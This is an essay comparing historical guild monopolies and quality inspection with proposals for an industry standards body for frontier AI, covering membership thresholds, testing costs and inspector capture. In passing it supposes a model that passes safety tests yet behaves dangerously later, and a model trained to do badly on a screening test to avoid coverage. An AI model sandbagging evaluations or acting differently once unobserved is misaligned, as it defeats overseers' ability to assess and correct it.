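S. R. Epstein, a well-known modern defender of guilds, doubted that their monopolies were worth much, because unlicensed producers and goods from other towns undercut them. *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (Epstein 1998) argues that guilds emerged to pass on skills, and that they also helped technology spread through migrant workers and gave inventors a temporary monopoly.

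Ogilvie agrees that guilds seldom enforced their monopolies perfectly, but points out that evading them was expensive. In 1706, illegal wigmakers in Paris were paying guild officials bribes worth one to two years of a journeyman's wages, which they would have had no reason to do if guild privileges were empty. The bribes are weaker evidence against Epstein's claim about skills, since a mastership could have been worth buying for the training and reputation that came with it. But training doesn't explain why guilds spent so much on keeping other people out.

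Epstein (2008), in *Craft guilds in the pre‐modern economy*, also complained that Ogilvie had treated her case study, the worsted cloth industry of Württemberg in southern Germany, as typical of Europe. He wanted more region-by-region measurement.

Prak and colleagues gathered records of more than 100,000 masters in 27 towns and 450,000 apprentices in 21, mostly from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They found that masters mostly did not save places for their sons and neighbors, as they should have done if membership brought large rents. Members' children made up fewer than one in five new masters in 40% of guilds, and half or more in only one guild in seven. About six guilds in ten drew most of their new masters from outside the town.

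Family ties were at least as strong in some trades without guilds. In industrial Lancashire, more than 60% of textile workers had followed their fathers into the trade. Nor were German guilds especially closed to migrants:

| Region | Locals among new masters | Members' children among new masters |
|---|---|---|
| German lands | 38% | 44% |
| England | 45% | Rarely above 20% |
| Low Countries | 58% | 27% |

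The German figure for members' children falls to 36% without Wildberg, a town of fewer than 2,000 people where over 90% of weavers followed their fathers. Wildberg is in the Württemberg district that Ogilvie studied, which supports Epstein's complaint that her case was unusual. But guilds in small towns tended to be more closed, while large towns needed migrants to keep up their population. Because so many guilds were in small and medium-sized towns, most guilds may have been fairly closed even though most masters belonged to open ones.

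The two sides disagree less about the numbers than the tone of their dispute suggests. In Ogilvie's own sample of 499 guilds, only 37% of members were sons of members. The historian Eric Wilhelm, whose dissertation Wabash College (2025) describes, said the two camps "can even accept many common facts and interpret them in different ways."

Much of the disagreement arises because the share of outsiders measures who got in, but not how many people the guild turned away or discouraged from applying. Suppose a town has work for 100 bakers, the guild allows only 20, and every vacancy goes to a stranger. The guild would look open, but bread would still be expensive. A guild might prefer strangers because they paid higher fees, in which case the masters would collect their economic rent through entry fees. Prak and colleagues did not measure prices. They conclude that the burden on consumers should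 have been modest, but they acknowledge that some guilds had annual quotas and exclude those with strict quotas from this conclusion.

The comparison leaves out women because almost all guilds excluded them. The count of members' children also misses men who married into the trade. In Hildesheim, which may be exceptional, 35% of new masters were masters' sons, but about another 60% had married into a master's family. Prak and colleagues estimate that in most cities where marriage brought guild privileges, counting these men would raise the share of relatives to around half. Their study makes it hard to describe the guilds of large towns as closed family clubs, but it is much weaker evidence about whether those guilds restricted supply.

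### A Swedish town without guilds

A better test would compare a place where guilds were removed with similar places that kept them. Sweden offered roughly this comparison after 1771, when the state created a free town for metalworkers at Eskilstuna while guilds elsewhere in the country kept their privileges until the 1840s. *Guilds and Growth* (Berger and Jensen, 2023) used the episode as a natural experiment.

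No other Swedish town was quite like Eskilstuna, so researchers compared it with a synthetic one, a weighted average of other towns that resembled Eskilstuna before the change. For instance, if Eskilstuna had been growing at 2% a year, an equal mix of a town growing at 1% and another growing at 3% would match it. The estimated effect is the gap that opens up between Eskilstuna and the synthetic town after the change.

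After Eskilstuna's guilds ended, its growth and its shift toward industry both accelerated sharply compared with the synthetic town. A century later it was among the fastest-industrializing cities in Sweden, which Berger and Jensen attribute to the mechanical skills its people had developed early. This is a problem for Epstein's theory, because those skills developed in a town without guilds.

This is stronger evidence of harm than a comparison between whole countries, but it covers only one town. The state chose a place and an industry to promote, and Larson, in *Metal and Machine Industry*, dates the town's real wrought-iron industry from the years after 1771, when the free town received its privileges. The effect of abolishing guilds is therefore difficult to separate from the effect of official favor. Some of the growth may also have come from artisans who left guild towns, in which case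 Eskilstuna gained partly at its neighbors' expense. A boom in a metalworking town is also weak evidence of how much a bakers' guild cost the people of Stockholm.

A general statute of 1669 forbade closed guilds in Sweden and required guilds to admit anyone who had learned the trade honestly and well, according to the historical handbook *Sweden*. A magistrate had to attend every guild meeting. If guilds were still holding back other Swedish towns a century later, either these safeguards were too weak or officials had stopped enforcing them.

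### Why guilds lasted

Guilds prospered for more than five hundred years, which Epstein attributed to their usefulness. But their survival shows they were useful only if the people they made poorer could have abolished them.

In a hypothetical town of 2,000 households, a guild of 20 masters imposes restrictions that cost each household one day's wages a year, or 2,000 days' wages in total. The masters gain 1,500 and pass 300 of that to the ruler. The town and its ruler together are worse off by 500 days' wages every year. But the guild could last indefinitely, because each master keeps 60 days' wages, which is well worth a few meetings and petitions, the ruler would lose 300 by abolishing the guild, and no household would spend more than one day's wages a year to fight it.

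Ogilvie explains the survival of real guilds in much the same way, and compares them to slavery and serfdom, which also lasted a long time. A useful guild would have survived as well, so the argument means only that guilds' long survival is not evidence that they were useful or harmful.

The way guilds ended is not much more informative. France abolished its own in 1791 and then imposed abolition on countries it conquered. Austria, Spain and several other states kept theirs until the 1860s or later, and most gave them up only after long political conflict. Where the law protected a guild, customers had few legal alternatives, which weakens any defense of guilds on the grounds that customers never deserted them.

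### Weak guilds in rich economies

Customers had more choice in England and the Low Countries (roughly modern Belgium and the Netherlands), where the authorities gradually stopped enforcing guild privileges from about 1500. Industry spread into the countryside and, in England, to towns such as Birmingham and Manchester that had no guilds. These economies grew faster than those of Spain, Scandinavia and the German lands, where rulers continued to protect guilds.

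Ogilvie takes this as evidence that strong guilds slowed growth, while accepting that association is not causation. The countries with strong guilds also had militaristic states and rapacious landlords, and farming was a much larger part of the economy than anything guilds controlled. She also cites two studies that compare cities. In one study of 85 cities, population grew more slowly after guilds revolted and won seats on the town council. In the other, of 282 German-speaking cities, population grew more slowly where guilds had more representation on the council.

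Wilhelm, by contrast, found that cities with craft guilds were larger and grew faster. The results can all be true, because a growing town attracts enough craftsmen to form guilds, and seats on the council give those guilds the power to keep newcomers out.

Epstein replied that Ogilvie underestimated the role of guilds in England and the Low Countries. If he was right, some of the richest economies in Europe had influential guilds, and guilds cannot have been as damaging as she thinks. Figures from Prak and colleagues lend him some support. Guilds in the Low Countries recruited more locally than German ones, and in London the share of locals among new masters rose from 28% to 59% over two centuries.

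A guild that recruits locally may still be unable to stop a merchant from buying cloth in the next village. Ogilvie notes that Amsterdam's guilds charged low fees and sometimes admitted women and Jews. She also notes that a member of any London guild could practice any trade, so a draper who thought the bakers were overcharging could open a bakery.

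## Whether guild inspection guaranteed quality

Many guilds inspected their members' goods, but historians disagree about whether buyers gained much from the inspections. Guild masters often defended their privileges by promising good workmanship. They warned that if anyone could weave, quality would collapse and customers would be cheated.

### From the loom to the seal

Unusually good records survive from Wildberg, the most densely industrial district in its part of Württemberg. Its weavers made worsted, a light woolen cloth, for export. Ogilvie (2004), in *Guilds, efficiency, and social capital*, worked out what the weavers' guild inspectors did from the guild's account books, which run from 1598 to 1760 with one long gap.

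A weaver took each finished cloth to the guild's sealing counter, where other weavers serving as sealers examined it and attached the guild's seal if it passed. The charters' articles on quality only set standard dimensions, so the sealers had little to check. A weaver could not legally sell a cloth without the seal, and the guild could also fine him if it failed, normally 15 Kreuzer, or about two days' earnings. For exceptionally bad work, the rules called for defacing the cloth and for the state to fine the weaver. The guild never considered expelling anyone over quality.

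Sealers could measure a cloth and spot an obvious flaw, but they could not tell how long it would last. That depended on the length of the fibers, the thickness of the thread and the chemistry of the dye, since cheap dyes ran in the rain.

### Guild products as brands

*Brand Names Before the Industrial Revolution* (Richardson 2008) argues that guild inspection worked, at least between the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries. Medieval buyers needed the protection. A cheap tunic cost about 15% of a craftsman's annual disposable income and 20% of a laborer's. Tools could shatter, armor could fail in battle, and tableware could contain lead. A family might buy a cooking pot once in a lifetime, from a traveling merchant it would never see again, and courts gave disappointed buyers little help.

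A single craftsman had little to gain from a good name, since few customers knew who had made what they bought, but a guild could build a reputation for a whole town. In Richardson's account, the guild first inspected members' work, banned the sale of shoddy goods and punished offenders. It then gave the town's goods a feature that buyers could recognize and outsiders could not cheaply copy, such as an unusual color, a distinctive weave, or pewter that rang at a particular pitch when tapped with a spoon. The name of the cloth or pewter worked as a brand even after the goods had passed through several middlemen.

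The recognizable feature kept out counterfeiters, but it did not stop a guild member from using bad wool in the town's famous weave. The more buyers trusted the weave, the more he could gain by cheating, so the brand's reliability depended on how good the inspections were.

Individual merchants had brands too, not just guilds. *Merchant Marks in Renaissance Italy and the Mediterranean*, a study of the Medici wool trade, describes marks that belonged to individual merchants and that governments and guilds protected. A merchant with his own mark had a personal reputation to protect.

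Epstein also defended guild inspection in his 2008 exchange with Ogilvie. He held that buyers mainly needed protection from the worst goods, so it was enough for a guild to enforce a minimum standard. His argument survives partly in quotations in Ogilvie's longer rebuttal, *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?* Epstein died before he could answer her, according to *the trouble with guilds*, an online summary of the dispute.

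### Sealers and their neighbors

In 1660 one of the Wildberg cloth sealers asked the town assembly to release him from the job because the sealing was going very badly and "when one says anything about it one incurs great enmity." He had to live and trade among the people whose cloth he was supposed to reject. Merchants complained about bad sealing for more than a century.

The weavers of Gera, in Thuringia, hid the maker's name from the sealers so that nobody would have to knowingly reject a relative's cloth. But by the late seventeenth century many exporters were ignoring the seal. In 1679 officials found weavers keeping as many as 500 cloths in their houses for the Leipzig fair, many of them unsealed.

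Wildberg's sealers also had little reason to become good at the job. The post rotated every two years by seniority, so that every master got a turn collecting the sealing fees. In York, the guild's own inspectors, called searchers, sold unsealed coverlets. Merchants in Valenciennes complained that inspectors grew careless once they had bought their offices.

Some of these complaints came from merchants who wanted better cloth for the same money and may have exaggerated. But merchants also checked for themselves. In 1686 one traveled to Wildberg to measure the sealing counter, which he suspected was too short, and merchants later inspected the seal and the workshops regularly. They probably would not have done this if they had trusted the guild.

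### Jacob Zeyher's cheap cloth

In 1661 the sealers did enforce the rules against one weaver, Jacob Zeyher, who complained that they would not seal the cloth he made for customers in Offenburg, outside Württemberg. He said he had to make it two ells wide because "the people want it like that from him." The sealers answered that his cloths were "absolutely terrible" and that he greatly harmed the craft by selling them very cheaply.

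Ogilvie accepts that Zeyher may have been cheating his customers. But Zeyher had sold to Offenburg for several years, and anyone there could measure the width of a cloth. If the customers knew what they were buying, the quality rule protected other weavers from a cheaper competitor rather than protecting the customers.

Epstein thought the guild was objecting to the misuse of its trademark. Ogilvie replies that the court minutes mention no misuse, and that Zeyher was willing either to get the seal or to sell without it, but the guild would allow neither. Her reading fits the minutes better. Refusing to seal bad cloth would have been enough to keep it from devaluing the seal, which the sealers could reasonably have worried about. By also stopping the sale, they made the seal a requirement for selling cloth.

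That difference explains much of the dispute over minimum standards. A ban prevents poor customers from choosing cheaper cloth that will wear out sooner, which a seal still allows. Ogilvie (2008) adds in *Rehabilitating the guilds*, her reply to Epstein, that bans drove cheap goods into the black market, where cheated customers had no legal remedy. Quality there may have varied even more.

Some officials at the time agreed. Ogilvie recounts that in 1758 Simon Clicquot-Blervache, a French inspector of industry, wrote that making mediocre or even bad goods was no less advantageous than making perfect ones, if the low price attracted buyers. He blamed the guilds and official regulations for pricing French goods out of the market.

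### What ordinances can prove

Much of the evidence for guild inspection comes from guild ordinances. Ogilvie objects that masters helped draft these rules and had good reason to mention quality, since it made their other privileges easier to defend. Even in the ordinances, quality was rarely the main subject. It took up 19% of the articles in the first Württemberg worsted charter (1589), 35% in the 1611 charter and 12% in the 1686 charter. Epstein considered it enough that most guild statutes mentioned quality.

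Counting articles is not a very good test either, because one strict article can matter more than twenty vague ones. A more serious problem is that rules don't show what inspectors did. Ogilvie notes in introducing her database of guild records that guilds' behavior is harder to establish than their rules.

Her most recent work on guild quality still relies on ordinances. In *Transplanting Craft Guilds to Colonial Latin America*, Griesshaber and Ogilvie (2025) used large language models to analyze the ordinances of guilds in colonial Mexico and Peru. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort individual sentences into economic categories so that researchers did not have to classify thousands of regulations by hand (*Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans*, 2025). They found long-term continuities but striking differences between the two colonies, particularly on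 product quality and training.

The two colonies had different rules on quality even though both belonged to the Spanish crown. This is some evidence against the idea that guild rules simply reflected what a craft required. But it doesn't show whether inspectors in either colony ever rejected bad work.

### What fines can prove

The Wildberg account books are better evidence, because they record fines the guild imposed. Of 632 offenses whose nature is known, 357 concerned quality. Epstein took this large number as a sign that the guild was serious about quality, but Ogilvie thinks it means the guild failed to deter offenses. The average fine for a quality offense was 0.36 Gulden, about three days' earnings, compared with 0.75 Gulden for infringing the guild's monopoly on production.

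Both treat 357 quality fines as a large number, but over about 145 years that is two or three a year in a guild that, by Ogilvie's count, had between 150 and 250 masters. With 200 masters, each could expect a quality fine about once every eighty years, so most would never have paid one. Averaged over a career, the fines cost a weaver about half an hour's earnings a year, less than almost any shortcut would have saved him.

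Few fines could also mean that there was little to punish. Two fines a year might come from an inspector who catches half of four bad cloths, or from one who catches 2% of a hundred. In Wildberg, the sealer's own complaint and the merchants' decision to check the cloth themselves make the lower detection rate more likely.

The fines may also understate the real penalty. A weaver who could not sell a cloth lost far more than 15 Kreuzer, and the tally of fines does not show how often sealers rejected cloth. If they rejected it regularly, inspection could have worked with hardly any fines. This is probably the best defense of the Wildberg guild, though a sealer afraid of his neighbors would have found it as hard to refuse a seal as to impose a fine.

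London's guilds, called companies, caught more people. About 30% of the members of the Apothecaries' and Stationers' Companies broke company rules in the early seventeenth century, though not all of those rules concerned quality. Penalties were also often light. Even someone who deliberately falsified goods might only have to apologize or promise to do better.

### How price controls lowered quality

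Some of the Württemberg guilds' other rules made the cloth worse. Weavers' guilds capped the profit on raw wool, so dealers supplied poor wool and sorted it carelessly. The guilds also capped the pay of spinners, most of whom were women. Spinners earned no more for fine yarn than for coarse, so they spun as fast as they could.

From 1650 the weavers had to sell everything to an association of merchants and dyers in the town of Calw, at fixed prices and up to fixed quotas. The association had to buy each weaver's quota whether the cloth was good or bad, and could not pay extra for better work. A price above cost can give a producer a reason to stay honest, but only if he loses sales when he cheats, which did not happen in Württemberg.

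Medieval English guilds may have faced more competition. Richardson (2004) examined their charters, statutes and court precedents and concluded that they did not hold legal monopolies in the modern sense. In a later account of brand names, he described guilds from different towns competing for the same distant customers, so a town that let its standards slip could lose business to another. He and Ogilvie may therefore both be largely right about the places and periods they know best.

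### Merchants, towns and states as inspectors

Most European worsted industries had guild inspection. Ogilvie compares them with industries that had weaker guilds, other inspectors or no inspectors at all:

| Place | Who checked the cloth | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Württemberg | Guild sealers, later merchants too | Quality compared poorly with more successful rivals |
| Gera | Guild sealers in principle, though many traders avoided them | Consistently better cloth than Württemberg's |
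| Maubeuge, French Flanders | The guild, carefully by its own account | Lost its customers to cheaper rural cloth and was dead by 1750 |
| Igualada, Catalonia, after 1723 | Merchants, in their own workshops | Quality rose enough to compete in export markets |
| Sweden, from 1739 | Local Hallmark Courts, which replaced guild controls | Makers could organize the work as they liked if the finished cloth passed |
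| West Riding of Yorkshire | Merchants, when they bought the cloth | Became Europe's most successful worsted industry by selling "cheap and nasty" cloth |

Igualada is the most useful case for judging inspection itself, because quality improved in the same town after the weavers' guild had to relax its rules. Another likely cause of Gera's higher quality was more even yarn, which its merchants got by refusing to follow the guild's cap on spinners' pay.

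The West Riding example is less informative than Ogilvie suggests. She measures quality by what customers wanted, so an industry that sells a lot of cloth counts as having the right quality almost by definition. That is a fair standard for cheap cloth, but it doesn't show whether merchants were better than guild sealers at finding hidden faults. The West Riding may also have succeeded for reasons unrelated to inspection.

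Maubeuge is a problem for both sides. If its guild was as careful as its weavers claimed, guild inspection could work, but buyers would not pay for the result. Ogilvie's 2007 paper lists Maubeuge among eight industries that secured suitable quality with weak guilds or none, which is hard to reconcile with her earlier description of it.

The comparison does show that buyers had workable alternatives. Merchants told a parliamentary inquiry in 1806 that they never relied on the official stamp, even for better Yorkshire woolens. They had the cloth measured in their own warehouses before they paid.

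### Training as a guarantee of skill

A guild could also try to guarantee quality by controlling who made the goods. Epstein put training at the center of his theory. If a guild made sure every master had learned the trade properly, customers would have less need to inspect each purchase.

Many guild masters never served an apprenticeship. In the mid-eighteenth century, fewer than half of the Paris goldsmiths' new masters had served a proper one. The guild admitted a quarter of them through special privileges and a third as masters' sons who had not been apprentices. Among the ribbon makers of Rouen, fewer than one in ten had served a proper apprenticeship. The goldsmiths' figures are more worrying, since few buyers could tell how much gold was in a ring.

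A master's son who skipped the apprenticeship may still have learned the trade by working beside his father from childhood. In 1681 a Thuringian merchant said that masters' sons among the town weavers hardly ever traveled as journeymen, made no masterpiece, and did not know how to do anything. But he was explaining why he bought from rural weavers outside the guild, so he was not a neutral witness.

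Widows provide a better test. They made up 14% of worsted weavers in the town of Wildberg and about 11% in the surrounding villages. The guild had never trained them, yet they ran workshops for an average of ten years and sold cloth that passed inspection. Nearly a fifth had been married for six years or less, less time than a man had to spend as an apprentice and journeyman. In 1717 none of Wildberg's widows employed an apprentice or journeyman who could have done the skilled work for them.

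The widows' cloth passed inspection, which did not prove much because the inspections were lax, but merchants also bought it. This was probably because worsted weaving was easy to learn. One eighteenth-century English observer thought an ordinary boy could learn weaving in six months. Epstein argued that this made worsted a special case, and Ogilvie replied that other crafts, including scythe making, had guilds in some regions and operated without them in others. Masters and apprentices could also sign private contracts, which courts enforced.

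Goldsmiths may still have needed considerable training, but the guild certificate was a poor guide to skill because a guild would issue it to a master's son or someone who paid, without testing his ability. In 1780 a Württemberg legal treatise stated that a woman could not properly practice a craft "even if she understands it just as well as a male person."

### Hazards that buyers cannot see

The Yorkshire merchants' method would not work for the most dangerous AI capabilities. A merchant could measure the cloth himself, and he lost money if it was bad. A company that licenses an AI model can likewise test whether the model answers customers correctly. But the company would struggle to find out whether the model could help a stranger build a pathogen, and it has little reason to pay for that testing.

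Giving customers what they want would not be enough either. Zeyher's buyers took the risk of poor cloth themselves, so a ban did them no obvious good. When products harm people who didn't buy them, a minimum standard that removes those products from sale can be justified even if every customer objects, although a dominant company could still use the standard to block a cheaper rival.

Sweden's rule judged the finished cloth and let makers choose their methods. This approach is attractive because it leaves room for new methods, but it works only if the test reveals what matters. If a model can pass its safety tests and still behave dangerously later, inspectors also need to know how the developer trained it and what controls the developer uses.

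Inspectors of frontier AI would face almost the same difficulties as the Wildberg sealers. The field is small, and an inspector who expects to work at one of the labs someday has a reason to avoid making enemies there. Gera's solution of hiding the maker's name would be hard to copy, since there are only a handful of leading models and a tester would probably recognize each one. Inspectors would also be tempted to measure whatever is easiest to measure, as the sealers did. A body such as SAFA would add little by repeating benchmarks that any customer can run.

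Even an inspector who looks for hidden hazards may misuse the power. Pewter containing lead could poison its owner, so buyers had good reason to want it checked. The London pewterers' company did inspect pewter, but it fined provincial workshops "on the flimsiest pretext," according to a study Ogilvie cites. It profited from the fines and from selling the metal it seized, and shared the proceeds with the Crown, which enforced the company's charter.

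## Membership: who is covered and who bears the cost

In a guild, the masters who had to obey the rules also voted on them, and only they could legally sell. A body for frontier AI has to decide who must obey its rules, who may vote on them, and who may sell a model without its approval, and these can be three different groups.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a self-regulatory organization (SRO) supervised by a government agency. American frontier developers would follow the SRO's rules and vote on them. Foreign developers would follow the rules without a vote or a board seat, partly because foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances that some of the testing requires. American cloud companies could not offer a foreign model until the SRO had certified it. Companies that deploy open-weight models would not take part in the SRO and would follow rules set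 by the supervising agency.

The third line matters most to a company's survival. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis eventually wants to make testing compulsory for every frontier-class model, wherever it came from. A company that stayed out of the body could then still need its permission. A Cato Institute essay warns that billions of dollars and years of research could depend on a decision by "an ostensibly private body."

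A company that is bound by the rules but has no vote can expect the voting members to be careless with its money. A company too small to be bound by the rules is also at risk, because it usually has no vote either and may grow until it is subject to rules that its larger rivals wrote. For this reason, Thomas wants the definition of a frontier developer to include startups that build new models.

### Defining a frontier developer

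The simplest definition counts the arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. Thomas would start at 10^26 operations, which only a handful of models on the market exceed. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) accepts the same figure as a placeholder but calls operation counts both too broad and too narrow as a measure of risk. Such a threshold could cover a huge weather-forecasting model and miss a much smaller one that is very good at breaking into computers.

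Developers can also get around a compute threshold fairly easily. They can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the operations. They can also use more computing when the model answers a question, which doesn't count as training. Thomas would let the supervisor designate companies that are plainly structured to evade the rules, but this wouldn't address ordinary improvements in training methods. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 10^25 in two years.

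A capability threshold avoids this problem because it depends on what a model can do. Google wants to promptly replace the 10^26 figure with one based on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it crosses the threshold. A cheap screening test would keep the cost down for most developers, but a developer who wants to stay exempt can train the model to do badly on it or submit a weaker version.

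In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis expects some companies to want to be covered. Any organization whose models met the benchmarks could become a designated Frontier Lab, and the title would carry "significant prestige." If large customers came to insist on the designation, exemption would help small developers less, because they would need the title to sell to those customers.

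Money is the third possible measure. Anthropic (2026) combines it with training compute in its June policy framework, which covers developers that build models taking more than 10^25 operations to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A year earlier, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million. The higher figure exempts more of Anthropic's smaller competitors, which is at least mild evidence that the company does not want to burden them.

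The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, sorts developers into tiers. In the July version, which its sponsors have since revised, the large tier began at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, and the very large tier at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that development spending counts whether a company books it as an expense or as an investment. This rule is meant to keep companies from changing tiers by changing their accounting.

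Small differences in wording matter a great deal. Here are four invented developers under four of these rules:

| Developer | 10^26 operations | Anthropic's definition | FRONTIER Act, large tier or above (July) | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant: 5 × 10^26 operations, $50 billion revenue, $30 billion spending | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Secretive lab: 2 × 10^26, no revenue, $2 billion spending | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
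| Startup: 2 × 10^26, $100 million revenue, $400 million spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Copier: 5 × 10^24, $50 million revenue, $60 million spending, with a model that is excellent at hacking | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The secretive lab falls outside the bill's large tier because the bill requires both revenue and spending, while Anthropic proposes requiring either one. The copier is the most worrying case because only a capability test would cover it.

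California faces the same choice in updating its frontier AI law. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists criteria for a definition that include how simple it is to apply and whether outsiders can verify it. Revenue does well on both, though a private company may not publish it. Outsiders can only estimate how many operations were used to train a model, and they need access to the model to measure its capabilities. The more closely a definition tracks danger, the harder it is to check, so a body will probably need a crude definition to decide who must take the screening test and a capability test to decide who faces the full program.

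Someone also has to keep updating the membership threshold. Thomas gives that job to the government supervisor because incumbents would have an interest in setting the threshold to their own advantage, and the Cato essay gives it to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. Google would let either the federal standards institute or the industry body do it. Under the reported plan for SAFA, the industry body would do it alone. It isn't obvious whether incumbents would want a low threshold or a high one, because a low threshold imposes costs on their challengers but also gives them votes.

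### What testing costs a small company

Suppose a full testing program costs $20 million a year regardless of the developer's size. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. If neither lost customers, the larger company could recover the cost with a price increase nobody would notice, while the smaller one would have to raise its prices by a fifth.

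The $20 million is only an illustration, and real estimates vary widely depending on what they include. Running standard tests is cheap. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, ran nine models through nine benchmarks for about $40,000. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that a company selling high-risk AI would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Those figures are for products such as hiring software and don't cover tests for bioweapons or cyberattacks.

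Those tests require people who are hard to hire. Thomas assumes a going rate of roughly $1 million a year for a high-quality AI engineer, so a team of ten would use up half of the $20 million before any spending on computing. A company that already employs such a team for its own purposes faces a much smaller additional cost than one that has to hire a team.

Thomas thinks that any participation costs are far smaller than the cost of frontier-scale computing. As a rough check, if a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, and the testing program adds 14% to that. The claim is clearly right for a company spending tens of billions on data centers, but 14% is a serious expense for a startup just over the threshold. At 10^25 operations, testing costs more than the $14 million spent on training, which is a good reason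 for Anthropic to add a revenue or spending test at that level.

Delay can cost more than the tests. The startup in the table spends $400 million a year, or about $33 million in the thirty days that Hassabis's plan allows for testing. If it has nothing else to sell during that time, its investors have to cover that spending.

A cutoff protects small companies from these costs but gives companies just below it a reason to stay there. Under Anthropic's definition, a developer that trains large models, spends less than $1 billion on research and earns $499 million would have to take on the whole program if it earned another $2 million, so it might well prefer to postpone a sale. Tiers make that jump smaller, as does applying only the relevant standards to each model. The Cato essay, which would split the job among several specialized evaluators, suggests that a model built for a single application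 could skip irrelevant standards.

The body can also change who pays. If the two companies in the first example split their combined $40 million cost by revenue, the large one would pay $39.9 million and the small one about $80,000. Thomas proposes something similar, a levy on companies that sell computing power, which they would pass on to their customers. The levy would cover the SRO's budget but not developers' own safety staff, so it would remove only part of the burden. Foreign and open-weight developers would also pay it, though they have no vote on how the money is spent.

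### What occupational licensing did to prices and quality

Modern occupational licensing provides far more evidence than AI does on the effects of requiring sellers to get permission, and most of it is discouraging. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of eleven studies of prices, and with better quality in only two of twelve studies of quality.

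In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson studied occupational licensing on a large online platform where people hire plumbers, painters and other home-service professionals. The platform displayed a professional's license only after verifying it, and verification times varied, so they could see whether customers became more likely to hire the same person once the license appeared. The license made little difference, and customers responded much more to prices and earlier customers' reviews. They also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser licensing rules. Where the rules were stricter, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the platform again.

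However, customer ratings are a weak test of safety. A customer who likes a new light fitting does not know whether the wiring behind it will start a fire in ten years. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) avoided this problem by using the dental records of new Air Force recruits, who had grown up in states with different licensing rules for dentists. Stricter licensing raised prices and dentists' earnings but did not improve the recruits' teeth.

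Midwifery is the best counterexample. American states and cities began requiring midwives to be licensed at different times between 1900 and 1940. Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees (2020) used these differences in timing to estimate that the requirement cut maternal deaths by 6% to 7%. Some midwives at the time had little training, and their mistakes could be fatal.

Frontier AI resembles midwifery in the severity of the possible harm and dentistry in how little a customer can observe, but both comparisons are limited. A state licenses a person once, based on training that changes slowly, while an AI body would have to approve a new product every few months. These studies also measured only the effects on customers, while a model's worst effects could fall on other people. Still, on this evidence, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the requirement, because such requirements usually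 raise prices but do not usually improve quality.

### The dispute over SAFA's scope

SAFA's planners reportedly do not expect to cover Meta or many open-weight developers at first, and 李 adds that they have not settled how membership will work. Protecting small firms cannot be the reason for leaving out Meta, which trained a model with more than 10^25 operations in 2024 and spends far more than $1 billion a year on research. Anthropic's definition would cover it. The planners may think Meta's models are not yet capable enough, or may have started with the companies that were willing.

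Open-weight developers have the strongest case that common rules would treat them unequally. A developer that sells access to its own servers can spread the cost of testing over every customer, but one that gives its weights away may earn nothing from the companies that use them. Thomas concludes that open-weight developers have no incentive to comply and puts the duty to do so on American companies that deploy their models. If fifty companies deployed the same model, each could have to pay for the same tests, so Thomas would have the supervisor keep a registry of models tested at public expense. Each deployer would attest, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards after testing.

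This arrangement is generous in some ways, since taxpayers would cover a cost that closed developers have to bear. But an unregistered model could not be deployed, and its makers would have had no say in the tests. Some of them are already organizing separately. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which had more than 120 members at the time, proposed its own guidelines, called SAFE, in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). A rival set of standards would give developers an alternative, which would limit what SAFA can charge or demand but also let a careless developer pick the easier rules.

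Smaller companies that sell closed models have a related complaint. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Cohere's chief executive, Gomez, compares the labs' plans to credit rating. In 1975 the SEC gave three rating agencies a special status and never published criteria for earning it. Twenty-five years later, still only three agencies had that status, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

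The SEC did recognize a few other agencies in the meantime, but mergers brought the number back to three. More agencies might not have prevented the disaster anyway. The companies that issued the securities paid for the ratings, and with more agencies to choose from, they might have found a lenient one even faster. But Gomez is right about the unpublished criteria. A body that grants a valuable status should say in writing how a newcomer can get it, and SAFA has not yet done so for its members or for the auditors it plans to accredit.

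Meta and Nvidia object to having a common body at all. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against one. He has also argued in public that competition and legal liability give each company enough reason to act on its own (CNA, 2026, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*). Like other arguments from market pressure, this one is more plausible for everyday failures than for catastrophes. Nvidia's Huang has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in the race, so it would lose sales if they slowed down. Both Meta and Nvidia are large enough not to need protection from a $20 million testing bill.

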